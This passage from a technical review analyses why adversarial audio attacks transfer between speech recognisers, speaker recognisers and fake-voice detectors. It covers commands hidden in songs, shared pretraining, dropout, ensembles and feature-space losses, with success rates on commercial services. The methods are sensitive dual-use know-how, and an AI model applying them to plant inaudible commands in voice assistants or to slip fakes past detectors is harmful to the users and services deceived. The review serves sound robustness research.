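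To test this, they used the same gradient method against an early version of DeepSpeech and combined it with a noise model designed for attacks played through a loudspeaker. The perturbation then has to keep working under disturbances during optimisation, which should prevent it from relying on fragile details. They hid ten phrases in two-second clips of songs. Five of the phrases transferred to Microsoft's speech service:

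| Phrase | Samples that fooled the surrogate | Next DeepSpeech version | Microsoft's programming interface | Microsoft's website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 | 90 |
| how is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 | 71 |
| open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 | 69 |

For four of the five phrases, the samples worked more often on Microsoft's interface than on the next version of the program they came from. This is hard to explain if similarity between models determines transfer.

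The scoring was lenient, since a sample counted as a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or in the top five from Microsoft's interface. Lenient scoring can't explain the disagreement over DeepSpeech, though, because the 2020 samples also failed a top-ten test. The samples for each phrase came from successive steps of one attack, so five phrases out of ten is a better summary than the hundreds of individual successes. For some of the other phrases, only fragments appeared in the transcripts, such as "bluetooth" from "connect bluetooth".

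Loudness is a bigger concern. At SNRs of about 4 to 12 dB, the perturbations had 6% to 41% of the song's power. Chen and colleagues don't test the plain attack at the same loudness, so their results don't separate the effect of the noise model from that of a stronger signal.

They also found that the timing of the letters was closer to that of synthetic speech in one- and two-second clips than in four-second clips, and that two-second clips gave the best results overall. The timing can be unnatural because CTC accepts a word at any speed, so an attack can make DeepSpeech output "weather" from sounds that last far longer or shorter than the spoken word. Recognisers that align letters with sound in different ways may give the same transcription when a word has natural timing and different ones when it doesn't. Transfer would then depend partly on how closely the hidden phrase resembles real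 speech.

Both sides cite *CommanderSong* (2018), which reports an attack that hides commands in songs. The surrogate was Kaldi, an open-source recogniser of an older type. The researchers gave the samples to two products of the Chinese company iFLYTEK, one as files and the other through a loudspeaker:

| Command | iFLYREC (files) | iFLYTEK Input (loudspeaker) |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane mode on | 66% | 0% |
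| Open the door | 100% | 100% |
| Good night | 100% | 100% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the success rate is the share of a command's words that the recogniser gets right. On that measure, 66% for a three-word command probably means that the recogniser got only two of the three words right. On DeepSpeech, no sample produced the right command.

The 2020 review suggests the difference may have arisen because iFLYTEK was using a fine-tuned version of Kaldi, which would make the target closely related to the surrogate. This is a guess about these products, based on an earlier iFLYTEK system. Chen and colleagues, several of whom had worked on CommanderSong, attribute the difference to the random noise included when the samples were made. The samples had that noise and the target may have been related to Kaldi, so this case can't show which explanation is right.

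As the researchers increased the noise that a sample had to withstand, the sample became less like the song and more like a recording of the spoken command. When they used silence in place of a song, the result sounded much like the command itself. A more robust perturbation may therefore transfer because it contains more of the features of speech that every recogniser has learned to detect. Even so, none of the 204 people in an online survey identified a word of the command in the finished songs, although about two-thirds noticed something abnormal in the samples meant for loudspeakers.

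Another test suggests that the main difficulty is finding a shared perturbation without access to the target. The researchers took ten samples that already fooled Kaldi and altered them with the Carlini-Wagner method until DeepSpeech also transcribed the chosen command. Kaldi still recognised the commands, so one recording can make two very different recognisers transcribe the same exact phrase.

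### Later tests on commercial services

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested the plain Carlini-Wagner attack on four commercial speech services, and none of the ten commands transferred to any of them. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023) reports that an attack made for DeepSpeech had an average transfer rate of only 0.1 on commercial services.

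Fang and colleagues did much better when they started from a faint recording of the command, instead of silence or noise, and adjusted it on surrogates. With a single surrogate, 81% of commands succeeded on average. With four surrogates of different types, all ten commands worked on all four services, at an average SNR of about 22 dB. The transcript had to match the command exactly, but a command counted as a success if at least one of its samples worked, so the rate for individual samples may be lower.

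These results support Chen and colleagues on the main point, that exact phrases can transfer to unrelated recognisers, and the idea that speech-like features help. In a test with 38 listeners, people wearing headphones recognised 23% of the hidden commands after a second hearing, compared with 4% through a laptop's speakers. Fang and colleagues used short, common commands, so it is unclear whether a long sentence would transfer as reliably.

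The two views are therefore largely compatible. Attacks fitted closely to one surrogate fail even on a near-identical model, and long outputs make the failure worse. Abdullah and colleagues overstated the problem only in treating it as inherent to speech recognisers.

### When any wrong transcript will do

In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran both kinds of attack between the same pairs of models. The surrogates were encoders, which turn sound into internal features, with a simple CTC output. The targets also had a decoder that produces the text piece by piece. Some models used LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and others used transformers, which compare all parts of the input with one another.

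| Surrogate and target | Target's WER on clean speech | WER after untargeted attack | WER against the chosen sentence after targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to LSTM (same encoder) | 5% | 121% | 86% |
| LSTM to transformer | 4% | 34% | 108% |
| Transformer to LSTM | 5% | 14% | 96% |

The last column compares the output with the sentence the attacker wanted, so 0% would mean complete success. Targeted transfer failed in every pair, even when the two models had the same encoder. In that pair, the untargeted attack completely ruined the transcripts. Loudness can't explain the difference, because the untargeted perturbations were slightly fainter, with a limit of 25 dB compared with an average of 23 dB for the targeted ones on the LSTM surrogate.

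Between models with different encoders, untargeted transfer was only partial, and some of it may not be transfer at all. Olivier and Raj also tried perturbations computed on a pretrained model, Wav2Vec2, that had little in common with these targets. They raised the LSTM target's WER to 7% at 30 dB and 23% at 20 dB. The 14% in the table, at 25 dB, is about what one would expect from any unrelated perturbation. The transformer is different. The unrelated perturbations raised its WER to only 8% even at 20 dB, so the 34% it reached with a fainter perturbation from the LSTM surrogate looks like real transfer. (Recognisers with shared pretraining were the exception throughout, and even targeted attacks partly transferred between them.)

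More recent untargeted results are just as mixed. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports WERs of 40% or more on several unseen recognisers. But in *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to disrupt live speech recognition by predicting what the speaker will say next. Its perturbations raised the WER of Wav2Vec2, the model it was trained against, from 2% to 36%, but did not transfer to Whisper. A single perturbation for all recordings, also made on Wav2Vec2, left HuBERT with a WER of only 8.5%.

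*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) names dependence on specific output targets as one reason that attacks on speech transfer poorly. Removing the target helps, but it may not be enough. Attacks on the speech denoiser Demucs don't have to produce particular words, yet they still failed to transfer between its versions. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* computed perturbations on two versions together and tested them on a third. The output quality fell a little, but the speech remained intelligible.

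## How shared pretraining makes attacks transfer

Recognisers that begin with self-supervised pretraining are the main exception to the rule that chosen sentences rarely transfer. These networks first learn to predict hidden parts of unlabelled audio, then learn to transcribe from recordings with transcripts. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) transferred whole English sentences between such models, at least in part. In earlier DeepSpeech experiments led by Abdullah, no sample transferred.

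### A chosen sentence on unseen models

Most of the pretrained models in the study have nearly the same design. A convolutional network reads the waveform, a transformer processes the result, and a final layer scores every character for each frame. The models differ mainly in their pretraining task. Wav2Vec2 identifies the true hidden segment among false ones, HuBERT predicts which cluster of similar sounds a hidden frame belongs to, and Data2Vec predicts features that a network computes from the surrounding speech.

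The researchers took 85 recordings of three to seven seconds from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and assigned each a target sentence of similar length, such as "What can this mean she said to herself". They then looked for the perturbation that minimised

$$L_1(x+\delta,y_t)+L_2(x+\delta,y_t)+c\,\|\delta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon$$

Here $y_t$ is the target sentence, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses of the two surrogates, the large versions of Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. The average SNR was 30 dB, so the perturbations had about a thousandth of the speech's power.

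The attack ran for 10,000 steps, long enough to fit the surrogates too closely. To limit this, the researchers left dropout on, which switches off random parts of a network at each step. They also used a third model, the small version of Data2Vec, to decide when to stop, keeping the perturbation that gave the lowest loss on that model. They did not use its gradients in the attack.

They scored each result as one minus the word error rate against the target sentence, with a minimum of zero. A score of 50% therefore means that roughly half the words were right, not that half the sentences matched the target exactly.

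| Target model | Audio used for pretraining | Score at 30 dB | Score at 22 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | audiobooks | 81% | 96% |
| Data2Vec Large | audiobooks | 66% | 86% |
| Wav2Vec2 Base | audiobooks | 56% | 63% |
| Wav2Vec2 Base, fewer transcripts | audiobooks | 54% | 60% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large, less audio | audiobooks | 51% | 49% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | audiobooks | 50% | 62% |
| WavLM Base | audiobooks and two other collections | 22% | 23% |
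| Wav2Vec2 Large | Common Voice | 20% | 36% |
| Four models without self-supervised pretraining | none | 6–8% | 1–4% |

Both surrogates were also pretrained on audiobooks, so the scores are highest where the pretraining data match. WavLM doesn't fit this pattern well, because it resisted the attacks even though its data included the surrogates' whole collection. Its pretraining also involved removing noise, which may have helped.

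The 6 to 8% scores in the last row may be little more than chance, since unrelated English sentences often share a few common words. A louder perturbation lowered these scores but raised nearly all the others.

Some of the success came from language models, which the researchers added where available to favour likely English in the transcripts. Because the targets were ordinary English sentences, the language models also corrected the attacker's errors. Without them, scores on the first six models fell to between 40% and 64%.

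As untargeted attacks, the same perturbations scored 100% on all eight pretrained models in the table, meaning the output had at least as many errors as the correct transcript had words. The four other models had error rates of 63% to 91%. The study has no random-noise control, but Xie and colleagues tested Wav2Vec2 with white noise at 20 dB, ten times the relative power of these perturbations, and the model's WER changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

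### Isolating the pretraining

The four models that resisted the targeted attack differ from the surrogates in design as well as in pretraining. Wav2Vec2 lacks the MFCC step and recurrent layer that Abdullah and colleagues found to reduce transfer. The researchers therefore trained two Wav2Vec2 networks without pretraining, on 960 hours of transcribed speech, and compared them with pretrained networks of the same design.

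The networks trained from scratch were much less accurate, which could have distorted the comparison. To correct for this, the researchers added pretrained networks that had learned to transcribe from only ten hours or one hour of speech. Each attack in this experiment used one surrogate and 1,000 steps, and the scores count characters instead of words:

| Target | WER on clean speech | Score with pretrained Large surrogate (960 hours of audio) | Score with pretrained Large surrogate (60,000 hours) | Score with from-scratch Base surrogate |
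|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Base, 10 hours of transcripts | 11.1% | 43% | 43% | 3% |
| Pretrained Base, 1 hour of transcripts | 24.5% | 41% | 37% | 3% |
| From-scratch Base | 11.3% | 11% | 7% | (same model) |
| From-scratch Large | 9.1% | 11% | 8% | 23% |

The targets in the first and third rows have the same design and almost the same accuracy, but the pretrained one scored four to six times as high. This is good evidence that pretraining makes a target more vulnerable, whatever its accuracy.

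However, the effect is weaker than it looks, because both 43% scores in the first row fell to zero when the researchers counted words. The attack moved the spelling towards the target sentence without getting the words right. HuBERT Large was a much better surrogate. Attacks made with it alone had word scores of 14% to 55% on six other pretrained models fine-tuned on all 960 hours of transcripts.

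The character score expected by chance is also uncertain. Olivier and colleagues note that two random sentences usually score 15 to 20% when compared, but many of the failed attacks scored only 2 or 3%. The baseline in these tests was evidently lower, and the 7 to 11% on networks trained from scratch could reflect a slight effect of the attacks.

Olivier and colleagues conclude that both the surrogate and the target need pretraining. The evidence that the surrogate needs it is weaker, because the pretrained network with ten hours of transcripts was also a poor surrogate. Its attacks scored 13% and 6% on the two pretrained Large networks, compared with 2 to 3% for the from-scratch network of similar accuracy. A more accurate network pretrained on Common Voice did no better, with 8 to 12% on the other pretrained models, so pretraining alone doesn't make a good surrogate.

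Dropout also affected how well the attacks transferred. The researchers plotted the attack's loss on one recording with and without dropout. Without it, the attack fooled the surrogate much sooner, but the loss on the other models was much worse. Dropout didn't help against networks trained from scratch, so it seems to be useful only when the models already have something in common.

The 2022 abstract calls self-supervised learning "the main cause" of the transfer. In the later workshop version, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, this became "a major cause", which fits the evidence better. (The researchers don't count success between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights as transfer, although that is the case that Nafez and colleagues study.)

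### The feature-overlap hypothesis

To explain these results, Olivier and colleagues start from an account of adversarial examples in image recognition. Networks learn many features, or patterns, that help predict the right answer but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. An attack works by changing these features, and it transfers if the target has learned the same ones.

Their argument then has three premises:

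1. A more exact goal makes the attack depend on more of the surrogate's features. A ten-class image classifier has ten possible outputs, while a five-word English phrase has about $10^{26}$.
2. An attack that depends on more features transfers only if the two models share more of them.
3. Self-supervised pretraining increases the number of shared features.

The third premise rests on the idea that transcription doesn't require every feature of speech. People can follow speech with most of its frequencies removed, for example, so one recogniser might rely on low frequencies and another on high ones. Predicting hidden audio is harder and requires a network to learn nearly everything about the signal, so two networks trained to do it should learn much the same features.

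The probabilities for independent features multiply, as they do for the letters of a target phrase. If the chance that the target model has learned each feature rises from 50% to 90%, an attack that depends on one feature becomes less than twice as likely to transfer. For an attack that depends on ten features, the chance of transfer rises from 0.1% to 35%. A modest increase in overlap would matter far more for attacks that aim to produce an exact sentence than for those with simpler goals.

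The researchers ran two experiments on how transfer depends on how precisely an attack specifies the target's output. In one, they attacked a classifier of small photographs, trying to make it rank its top $k$ labels in a particular order. They computed the attack on one network, the surrogate, and tested it on a deeper network of the same type. With $k=1$, just over 30% of the attacks transferred. As $k$ grew, the rate fell close to 10%, which is what guessing would give, while success on the surrogate stayed above 95%.

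The score was the share of ranking positions that were correct, so it didn't fall simply because there were more positions. But smaller margins between labels could also have lowered it. The researchers drew the target probabilities at random, which gives the top label an average lead of $1/k$ over the next one. At $k=10$ the lead is only 0.1, and a slight difference between the networks could reverse it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the number of features from the effect of the margin.

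The other experiment tested a less exact speech attack, in which the perturbation only had to put the word "But" at the start of the correct transcript. The researchers trained five small recognisers from different random seeds, without self-supervised pretraining. The perturbations worked at least 96% of the time on the surrogate, the model used to compute them. On the other four models they worked 18% of the time on average, ranging from 11% to 28% across pairs of models.

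For comparison, the paper cites the failure of full sentences on DeepSpeech, but it gives no full-sentence result for these five models. Multiplying the success rates of individual words could also account for much of the difference. If each word of a five-word phrase transferred 18% of the time, the whole phrase would transfer only about once in 5,000 attempts, whether or not the words relied on different features. The 18% rate does show that some targeted transfer is possible without self-supervised pretraining.

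Both experiments address the link between exact goals and poor transfer, but neither tests the third premise, that pretrained models have more features in common than models trained from scratch. Olivier and colleagues expected that overlap to be difficult to measure, so they didn't measure it and gave only the general argument above.

### Do pretrained models learn the same features?

Other researchers have compared what pretrained speech models represent, and their findings bear on the third premise of *Watch What You Pretrain For*, although that paper doesn't use them. In *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2020), models with the same pretraining task were always more alike than models with different tasks, and architecture mattered less. *Phone and speaker spatial organization in self-supervised speech representations* (2023) likewise reports that models with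 the same task tend to represent the same type of information, whatever their design.

*Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) traced sounds and words through the layers of several models and found that the pattern varied with the pretraining task. This supports the idea that pretraining shapes what a network learns.

Attacks don't always transfer best between models with the same pretraining task. When the surrogate was a Wav2Vec2 Large network pretrained on 60,000 hours of audio, the character score was 49% on HuBERT Large but only 37% on a Wav2Vec2 Large network pretrained on 960 hours. HuBERT Large was pretrained on the same audio as the surrogate, so shared data may matter more for transfer than a shared task.

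Similarity scores may also miss the similarities that matter to an attacker, because they compare how models respond to ordinary speech, while an attack depends on how models respond to tiny, carefully chosen changes. A test of the third premise would have to include recognisers trained from scratch.

Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, tested whether models share features. For each recording, they searched for a minimal set of frequencies that was sufficient for one model to give the same label, with at least half its original confidence, when everything else was removed. They then played only those frequencies to other models. If the models relied on the same parts of the sound, the label should have stayed the same.

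It usually didn't. The table gives the range of average rates at which other models accepted a model's sufficient signals, next to a rough rate for guessing:

| Task | Models | Other models gave the same label | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music genre | 5 | 20–29% | 10% |
| Emotion in speech | 5 | 11–25% | 14% |
| Fake speech | 3 | 30–83% | 50% |

Kelly and Chockler point out that the fake speech task has the highest rates but only two labels. One of its three models did worse than guessing. For the emotion task, the rates are barely above chance.

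All the models were fine-tuned from large pretrained networks, so the simple form of the overlap hypothesis predicts more agreement between models that started from the same network. Kelly and Chockler saw no sign of this. Two emotion models built on Wav2Vec2 accepted 12% and 5% of each other's signals, while a model built on Whisper accepted 79% of the signals from one of them. The three fake-speech detectors were all built on Wav2Vec2 and trained on the same data, but one accepted only 19% of the signals that were sufficient for another, while 86% transferred in the opposite direction.

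These results count against the idea that a common starting network is enough to make models use the same features, but they don't refute the hypothesis for speech recognition. A recording can contain several sufficient sets of frequencies, and the search finds just one, so a second model may reject that set even if it has learned the features in it. A few isolated frequencies are also unlike anything in the training data, whereas a faint perturbation leaves the whole recording in place. Kelly and Chockler note that their rates resemble those of transferred attacks in other research and suggest a connection, but they don't test it.

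### Speaker recognition

In *Who is Real Bob?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked speaker recognisers that had much in common but no self-supervised pretraining. They computed attacks on two systems to make them name a chosen speaker, then tested those attacks on other systems that differed in known ways.

One surrogate was an i-vector system, which condenses a recording into 400 numbers that describe the voice. The targets had to choose among five enrolled speakers or reject the recording:

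| Target system | Difference from the i-vector surrogate | Accepted as the chosen speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Five i-vector systems | one setting each | 100% |
| I-vector | all five settings at once | 72.5% |
| I-vector | training data | 67.5% |
| X-vector | a neural network produces the numbers | 40% |
| GMM | an older method that models a voice as a mixture of bell curves | 5% |

The researchers doubled the frame length, one of the five settings, from 25 to 50 milliseconds without reducing transfer. Such a change probably matters less to an i-vector system than to a peak matcher, because an i-vector summarises the whole recording.

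Transfer fell as the systems differed more, as the overlap hypothesis predicts. But transfer also depended on direction, which the degree of difference can't explain because it is the same both ways. Attacks computed on the GMM system fooled the i-vector system 62% of the time, while attacks computed on the i-vector system fooled the GMM system 5% of the time. Perhaps the GMM attack changed features that both systems use, while the i-vector attack relied on some that the GMM system doesn't use.

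The perturbations were also far louder than those for the pretrained speech recognisers. Their SNR was about 6 to 10 dB, so they had at least a tenth of the speech's power. The attack continued until the chosen speaker's score on the surrogate had a clear lead. As the researchers raised the required lead, transfer to the system with longer frames rose quickly to 100%. The rates in the table therefore depend on large leads and loud perturbations as well as on similarity.

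The result for the neural network may not be typical. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) describes an earlier study in which attacks computed on an i-vector system transferred well to an x-vector system.

Chen and colleagues tested attacks computed on the GMM system against Microsoft's Azure speaker identification service, whose design is secret. The service mistook the recordings for the chosen speaker 26% of the time. They also tried 200 recordings on Azure's service for verifying a single speaker, which rejected 190 as too noisy and accepted one.

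### Newer tests on speech recognisers

The most direct recent test comes from Xie and colleagues (2026), who trained a network to disrupt live speech with untargeted three-second perturbations at an SNR of 20 dB. When trained against Wav2Vec2, the network raised HuBERT's WER from 2% to an average of 11% across all timing settings, with a maximum of 19%. When trained against HuBERT, it raised Wav2Vec2's WER to 8% on average. Whisper-small, which the attack had not worked on, stayed close to its clean-speech WER in all four versions of the test.

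This matches the pattern in the 2022 study, since Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT use self-supervised pretraining and Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of labelled audio. But Whisper also takes a spectrogram as input instead of a waveform, and its decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged one. As Xie and colleagues acknowledge, all of these differences could contribute, so the test can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

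The two studies disagree about which model makes the better surrogate. Xie and colleagues found that attacks transferred better from Wav2Vec2 to HuBERT than the other way round, and suggest that Wav2Vec2's pretraining task gives it features that are easier to separate. In the 2022 experiments, attacks computed on HuBERT Large scored 72% at the character level on Wav2Vec2 Large, compared with 49% in the opposite direction. One attack was targeted and fitted to each recording, while the other was untargeted and had to work on speech that wasn't available when it was computed. A surrogate's value may therefore depend on the attack as well as on the model's pretraining.

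Whisper resists these attacks but is vulnerable to others. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) reports that direct attacks fool Whisper models of every size on most recordings, and that targeted attacks can make them output a chosen sentence. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a short sound that suppresses the transcript more than 97% of the time when played before speech. The sound is specific to the Whisper model the researchers computed it for, but they could also compute one that worked on several models by optimising it on all of them.

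How well attacks transfer in the other direction, from Whisper to self-supervised models, depends heavily on the method. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, most perturbations added directly to the waveform had little effect on HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. The attack through WavLM's speech features was much more effective, perhaps because HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 had learned some of the same features as WavLM in pretraining.

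## Other objectives designed for transfer

An attacker can choose which changes a perturbation has to survive during optimisation, even without control over how the target system learned to process sound. The robust loss sets this requirement by hand. It requires each new peak to be loud enough, and far enough from the old one, to show up on a somewhat different spectrogram too. Speech and speaker recognisers have no single known feature that would allow such a formula, so attacks on them try the perturbation on many versions of a surrogate or apply it to features that a network has learned.

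Many of these methods minimise an average:

$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_v\big[\ell_v(x+\delta)\big]\quad\text{subject to the budget}$$

Here $v$ is a randomly chosen version of the surrogate, $\ell_v$ is its loss, which shrinks as the output approaches what the attacker wants, and $\mathbb{E}_v$ is the average over versions. The versions may differ in the noise added to the input, in which units are switched off, or in the whole model. The perturbation should transfer if the target behaves like another version of the surrogate.

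### Random noise and transformations

Averaging over noise removes fine detail from the loss. Suppose the loss contains a ripple, $\sin(\omega u)$, as the input moves a distance $u$ in some direction. Averaging over noise spread evenly between $-A$ and $A$ gives

$$\frac{1}{2A}\int_{-A}^{A}\sin\big(\omega(u+r)\big)\,dr=\frac{\sin(\omega A)}{\omega A}\,\sin(\omega u)$$

A broad ripple with $\omega A=0.1$ keeps 99.8% of its height, while a narrow one with $\omega A=10$ keeps about 5%, with its sign reversed. The attack therefore follows the broad slopes of the loss. If models share those slopes and differ mainly in fine detail, the perturbation should transfer better.

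*Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* tested this with 20 audio clips, a single command ("turn off the light") and three commercial speech services. These are the totals over the three services:

| Change to the input at each step | Successes out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Noise up to ±4,000 | 27 |
| Noise up to ±8,000 | 22 |
| Noise up to ±12,500 | 0 |
| Noise up to ±17,500 | 11 |
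| Noise up to ±20,000 | 35 |
| Noise up to ±25,000 | 3 |
| Random samples set to zero | 36 |
| Average over four quieter copies | 39 |

The noise is presumably on the 16-bit scale, where the largest amplitude is 32,768. The researchers submitted each adversarial clip to the services up to 200 times while computing it and counted any success, so this isn't pure transfer. The attack without noise had the same number of attempts, though, so the noise seems to have helped.

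The zero at ±12,500 is odd. The paper suggests that moderate noise strengthens the attack, more noise disrupts the context a recogniser relies on, and very strong noise creates a new, misleading context. The test used only one command and 20 clips, so the optimisation may have gone badly at some settings. Sound quality also fell as the noise increased, and at ±20,000 the noise completely covered the music, so loudness probably accounts for part of the gain.

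A comparison by Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, controls loudness better. They altered AI-generated singing so that detectors of fake vocals would accept it as genuine. The targets combined eight pretrained speech networks with three kinds of detector, and every attack had the same surrogate access and the same limit on sample changes. Averaging the published rates over the 24 targets gives:

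| Attack | Fakes accepted as genuine |
|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 49% |
| Average over quieter copies, with momentum | 68% |
| Gradient smoothed over small time shifts | 71% |
| Random transformations of the input | 73% |
| Gradient corrected using nearby points | 76% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack (margin loss, no such averaging) | 76% |

Transformations and smoothing added 19 to 27 points to plain gradient descent. But the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a margin loss instead of cross-entropy, did just as well without them. Part of the weakness of the plain attack may therefore be the fading gradient of cross-entropy, which also limited transfer between image classifiers. (Another attack in the same comparison has four identical rates, to two decimal places, on two different detectors, so small differences in these results shouldn't carry much weight.)

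Noise averaging should fail when the target differs from the surrogate in a way that noise doesn't imitate. In song matching, white noise changes the magnitudes in a spectrogram but not the bin boundaries. Averaging over it would favour a new peak that exceeds its neighbours by a larger margin, but not one that is further from the original. A peak that has moved by one bin could have a large enough margin to withstand the noise and still, on a coarser grid, fall in the same bin as the original peak. Small random changes of speed or frame length would expose the problem.

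### Keeping dropout on

With dropout on, an attack that relies on a single unit of the surrogate fails whenever that unit is off. Suppose the perturbation's effect on the output is the sum of equal contributions from $k$ units, and dropout removes each unit with probability $p$. The effect then varies from step to step with a relative spread of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\,k}}$$

With $p=0.1$, the spread is 33% for one unit and 3.3% for a hundred. If the loss curves upwards, variation raises its average, so the optimiser can lower the average loss by distributing the effect over many units. A target that lacks a few of the corresponding features will still respond to the rest.

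An attack won't transfer to a target that lacks nearly all the features the attack exploits. This agrees with Olivier and colleagues' finding that dropout improved transfer between pretrained speech recognisers but didn't help against networks trained from scratch. Dropout removes features independently of one another, while a network trained differently may lack whole groups of them.

The "dropout" in the table of 60 trials is a different operation, which zeroes samples of the waveform instead of units in the network. If it keeps each sample $x_n$ half the time, the result is

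$$\tfrac12x_n+\tfrac12s_nx_n$$

where $s_n$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. This is the original at half amplitude plus noise of equal power that gets louder and quieter with the music. Its 36 successes are therefore further evidence about strong noise and tell us little about dropout inside a network.

### Several surrogates at once

An ensemble attack computes one perturbation on several surrogates, usually by minimising a weighted sum of their losses. A weakness that several models share is more likely to exist in another model, so Olivier and colleagues used two surrogates to transfer whole sentences.

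In attacks on speaker recognisers, however, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023, *QFA2SR*) found that adding the surrogates' losses with equal weights gave little benefit and sometimes transferred worse than using a single surrogate. They suspect this is because the models' scores have different scales. One common scoring method gives values between −1 and 1, while another is unbounded, so the model with the larger losses dominates the sum.

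Suppose $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of two surrogates' losses, with an angle $\theta$ between them. A small step of size $\eta$ down their sum changes the first loss by about

$$-\eta\,\|g_1\|\big(\|g_1\|+\|g_2\|\cos\theta\big)$$

If $g_2$ is three times as long as $g_1$ and $\cos\theta=-0.5$, the bracket is negative and the first loss gets worse. If the two are equally long, the bracket can't be negative, so neither loss gets worse. With three models, a step that improves two losses can still worsen the third, even if all three gradients are equally long.

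Chen and colleagues balance the models by subtracting each loss's running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation. This equalises how much the losses vary during the attack, which should also bring the gradients closer in length. In untargeted attacks, where any enrolled speaker will do, each surrogate may favour a different speaker and so pull the perturbation in a different direction. To prevent this, they combine the surrogates' rankings to choose one speaker for all of them.

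The full attack combined the balanced ensemble with random changes to the sound, such as echo, noise and altered speed, and to the features computed from it. Cross-entropy and a margin loss transferred less well than losses built for speaker recognition. The full attack succeeded 27% to 99.5% of the time on commercial services, depending on the service and the type of attack. Ordinary attacks transferred less than 6% of the time to most targets, even when surrogate and target had the same architecture, training data, features and scoring method. The commercial results are for the full attack, so they don't show how much the ensemble contributed.

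*Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* combines three speech recognisers in two ways. One version follows the gradient of a single randomly chosen model at each step, and the other follows a weighted average that favours models with smaller gradients. The random version succeeded in 41 of 60 tests and the weighted one in 35. The weighting formula may have caused the difference. If the program follows the printed formulas, it first divides each gradient by its mean absolute value and then gives it a weight proportional to $e^{-\|g\|}$. For a four-second clip of 64,000 samples, $\|g\|$ is about 317 if the values follow a bell curve and about 358 if extreme values are somewhat more common. A model with the smaller norm then gets $e^{41}$ times the weight of a model with the larger one, so the weighted average effectively uses only one model.

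Fang and colleagues chose four surrogates for their differences. Two were convolutional networks, which are good at local patterns, and two were transformers, which take in the whole recording. At each step, the attack goes through the models in random order. It computes each model's gradient at the current perturbation and at the points to which the preceding models would have moved it, then averages the gradients. The average gives more weight to directions that still help after the other models' updates.

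Their attack produced the intended commands on 16 open-source recognisers at an average SNR of about 20 dB, but ten of those are larger versions of the surrogates. The other six, four sizes of Whisper and two older convolutional networks, are better evidence of transfer. The starting point also matters, because the program begins with a recording of the command just loud enough for all four surrogates to transcribe it. A perturbation that works on all four therefore exists before the gradient steps begin, and those steps have to make the command harder to hear while keeping it recognisable.

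### Which surrogates to combine

Liao and colleagues also compared surrogates for their attack on fake-singing detectors. When they used the base and large versions of WavLM together, a detector built on a multilingual Wav2Vec2 network accepted only 57.1% of the fakes. The researchers conclude that similar surrogates make the perturbation fit their family too closely.

The best pair was Wav2Vec2 Base and WavLM Large, whose pretraining tasks the researchers consider complementary. This pair raised success on the multilingual network to between 81% and 93%, depending on the detector. Adding a third surrogate made almost no difference.

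Complementary pretraining is only one possible explanation, because the better pair also includes a relative of the network on which the WavLM pair had failed. Results on families not used as surrogates are more informative. The attack averaged 94% on UniSpeech networks and 83% on HuBERT networks. HuBERT is closely related to WavLM, though, and one detector built on its large version accepted only 55% of the fakes. The surrogates and targets were also trained on different parts of the same singing dataset, which probably helped.

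Transfer also suffered when Liao and colleagues paired two very different surrogates, the English WavLM Base and the multilingual Wav2Vec2 network. They attribute this to conflicting gradients, but they don't report the angle between the two models' gradients, so a difference in gradient length could also explain the result. Rescaling the gradients in the two-model formula would fix a difference in length, but it could do little for gradients that point in nearly opposite directions.

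### Changing features instead of samples

Ensembles look for a shared weakness by trying several models. An attacker can also start from features that many models are likely to share. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, took an existing attack on the speech recogniser DeepSpeech2 and added a second term to its loss:

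$$L=L_{\mathrm{attack}}+\beta\,\big[1-\cos\big(E(x+\delta),E(x_t)\big)\big]$$

Here $E$ gives the features from one layer of a pretrained speech network, $x_t$ is a recording of the target sentence, and $\beta$ is the weight of the new term. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction. The perturbation therefore has to both fool DeepSpeech2 and make the altered speech resemble the target recording in these features.

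They added the term to three attacks, including one designed for playback through a loudspeaker and a faster method called FAAG, and tested 200 recordings. The arrows show the change when the term was added:

| Attack | Alibaba | iFlytek | Whisper | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 12.5% → 38.5% | 26% → 62% | 29.5% → 60% | 8.8 → 8.8 dB |
| Loudspeaker attack | 22% → 40.5% | 36.5% → 64.5% | 38.5% → 60% | 7.6 → 8.1 dB |
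| FAAG | 5% → 27.5% | 20.5% → 41% | 10.5% → 42% | 15.0 → 13.1 dB |

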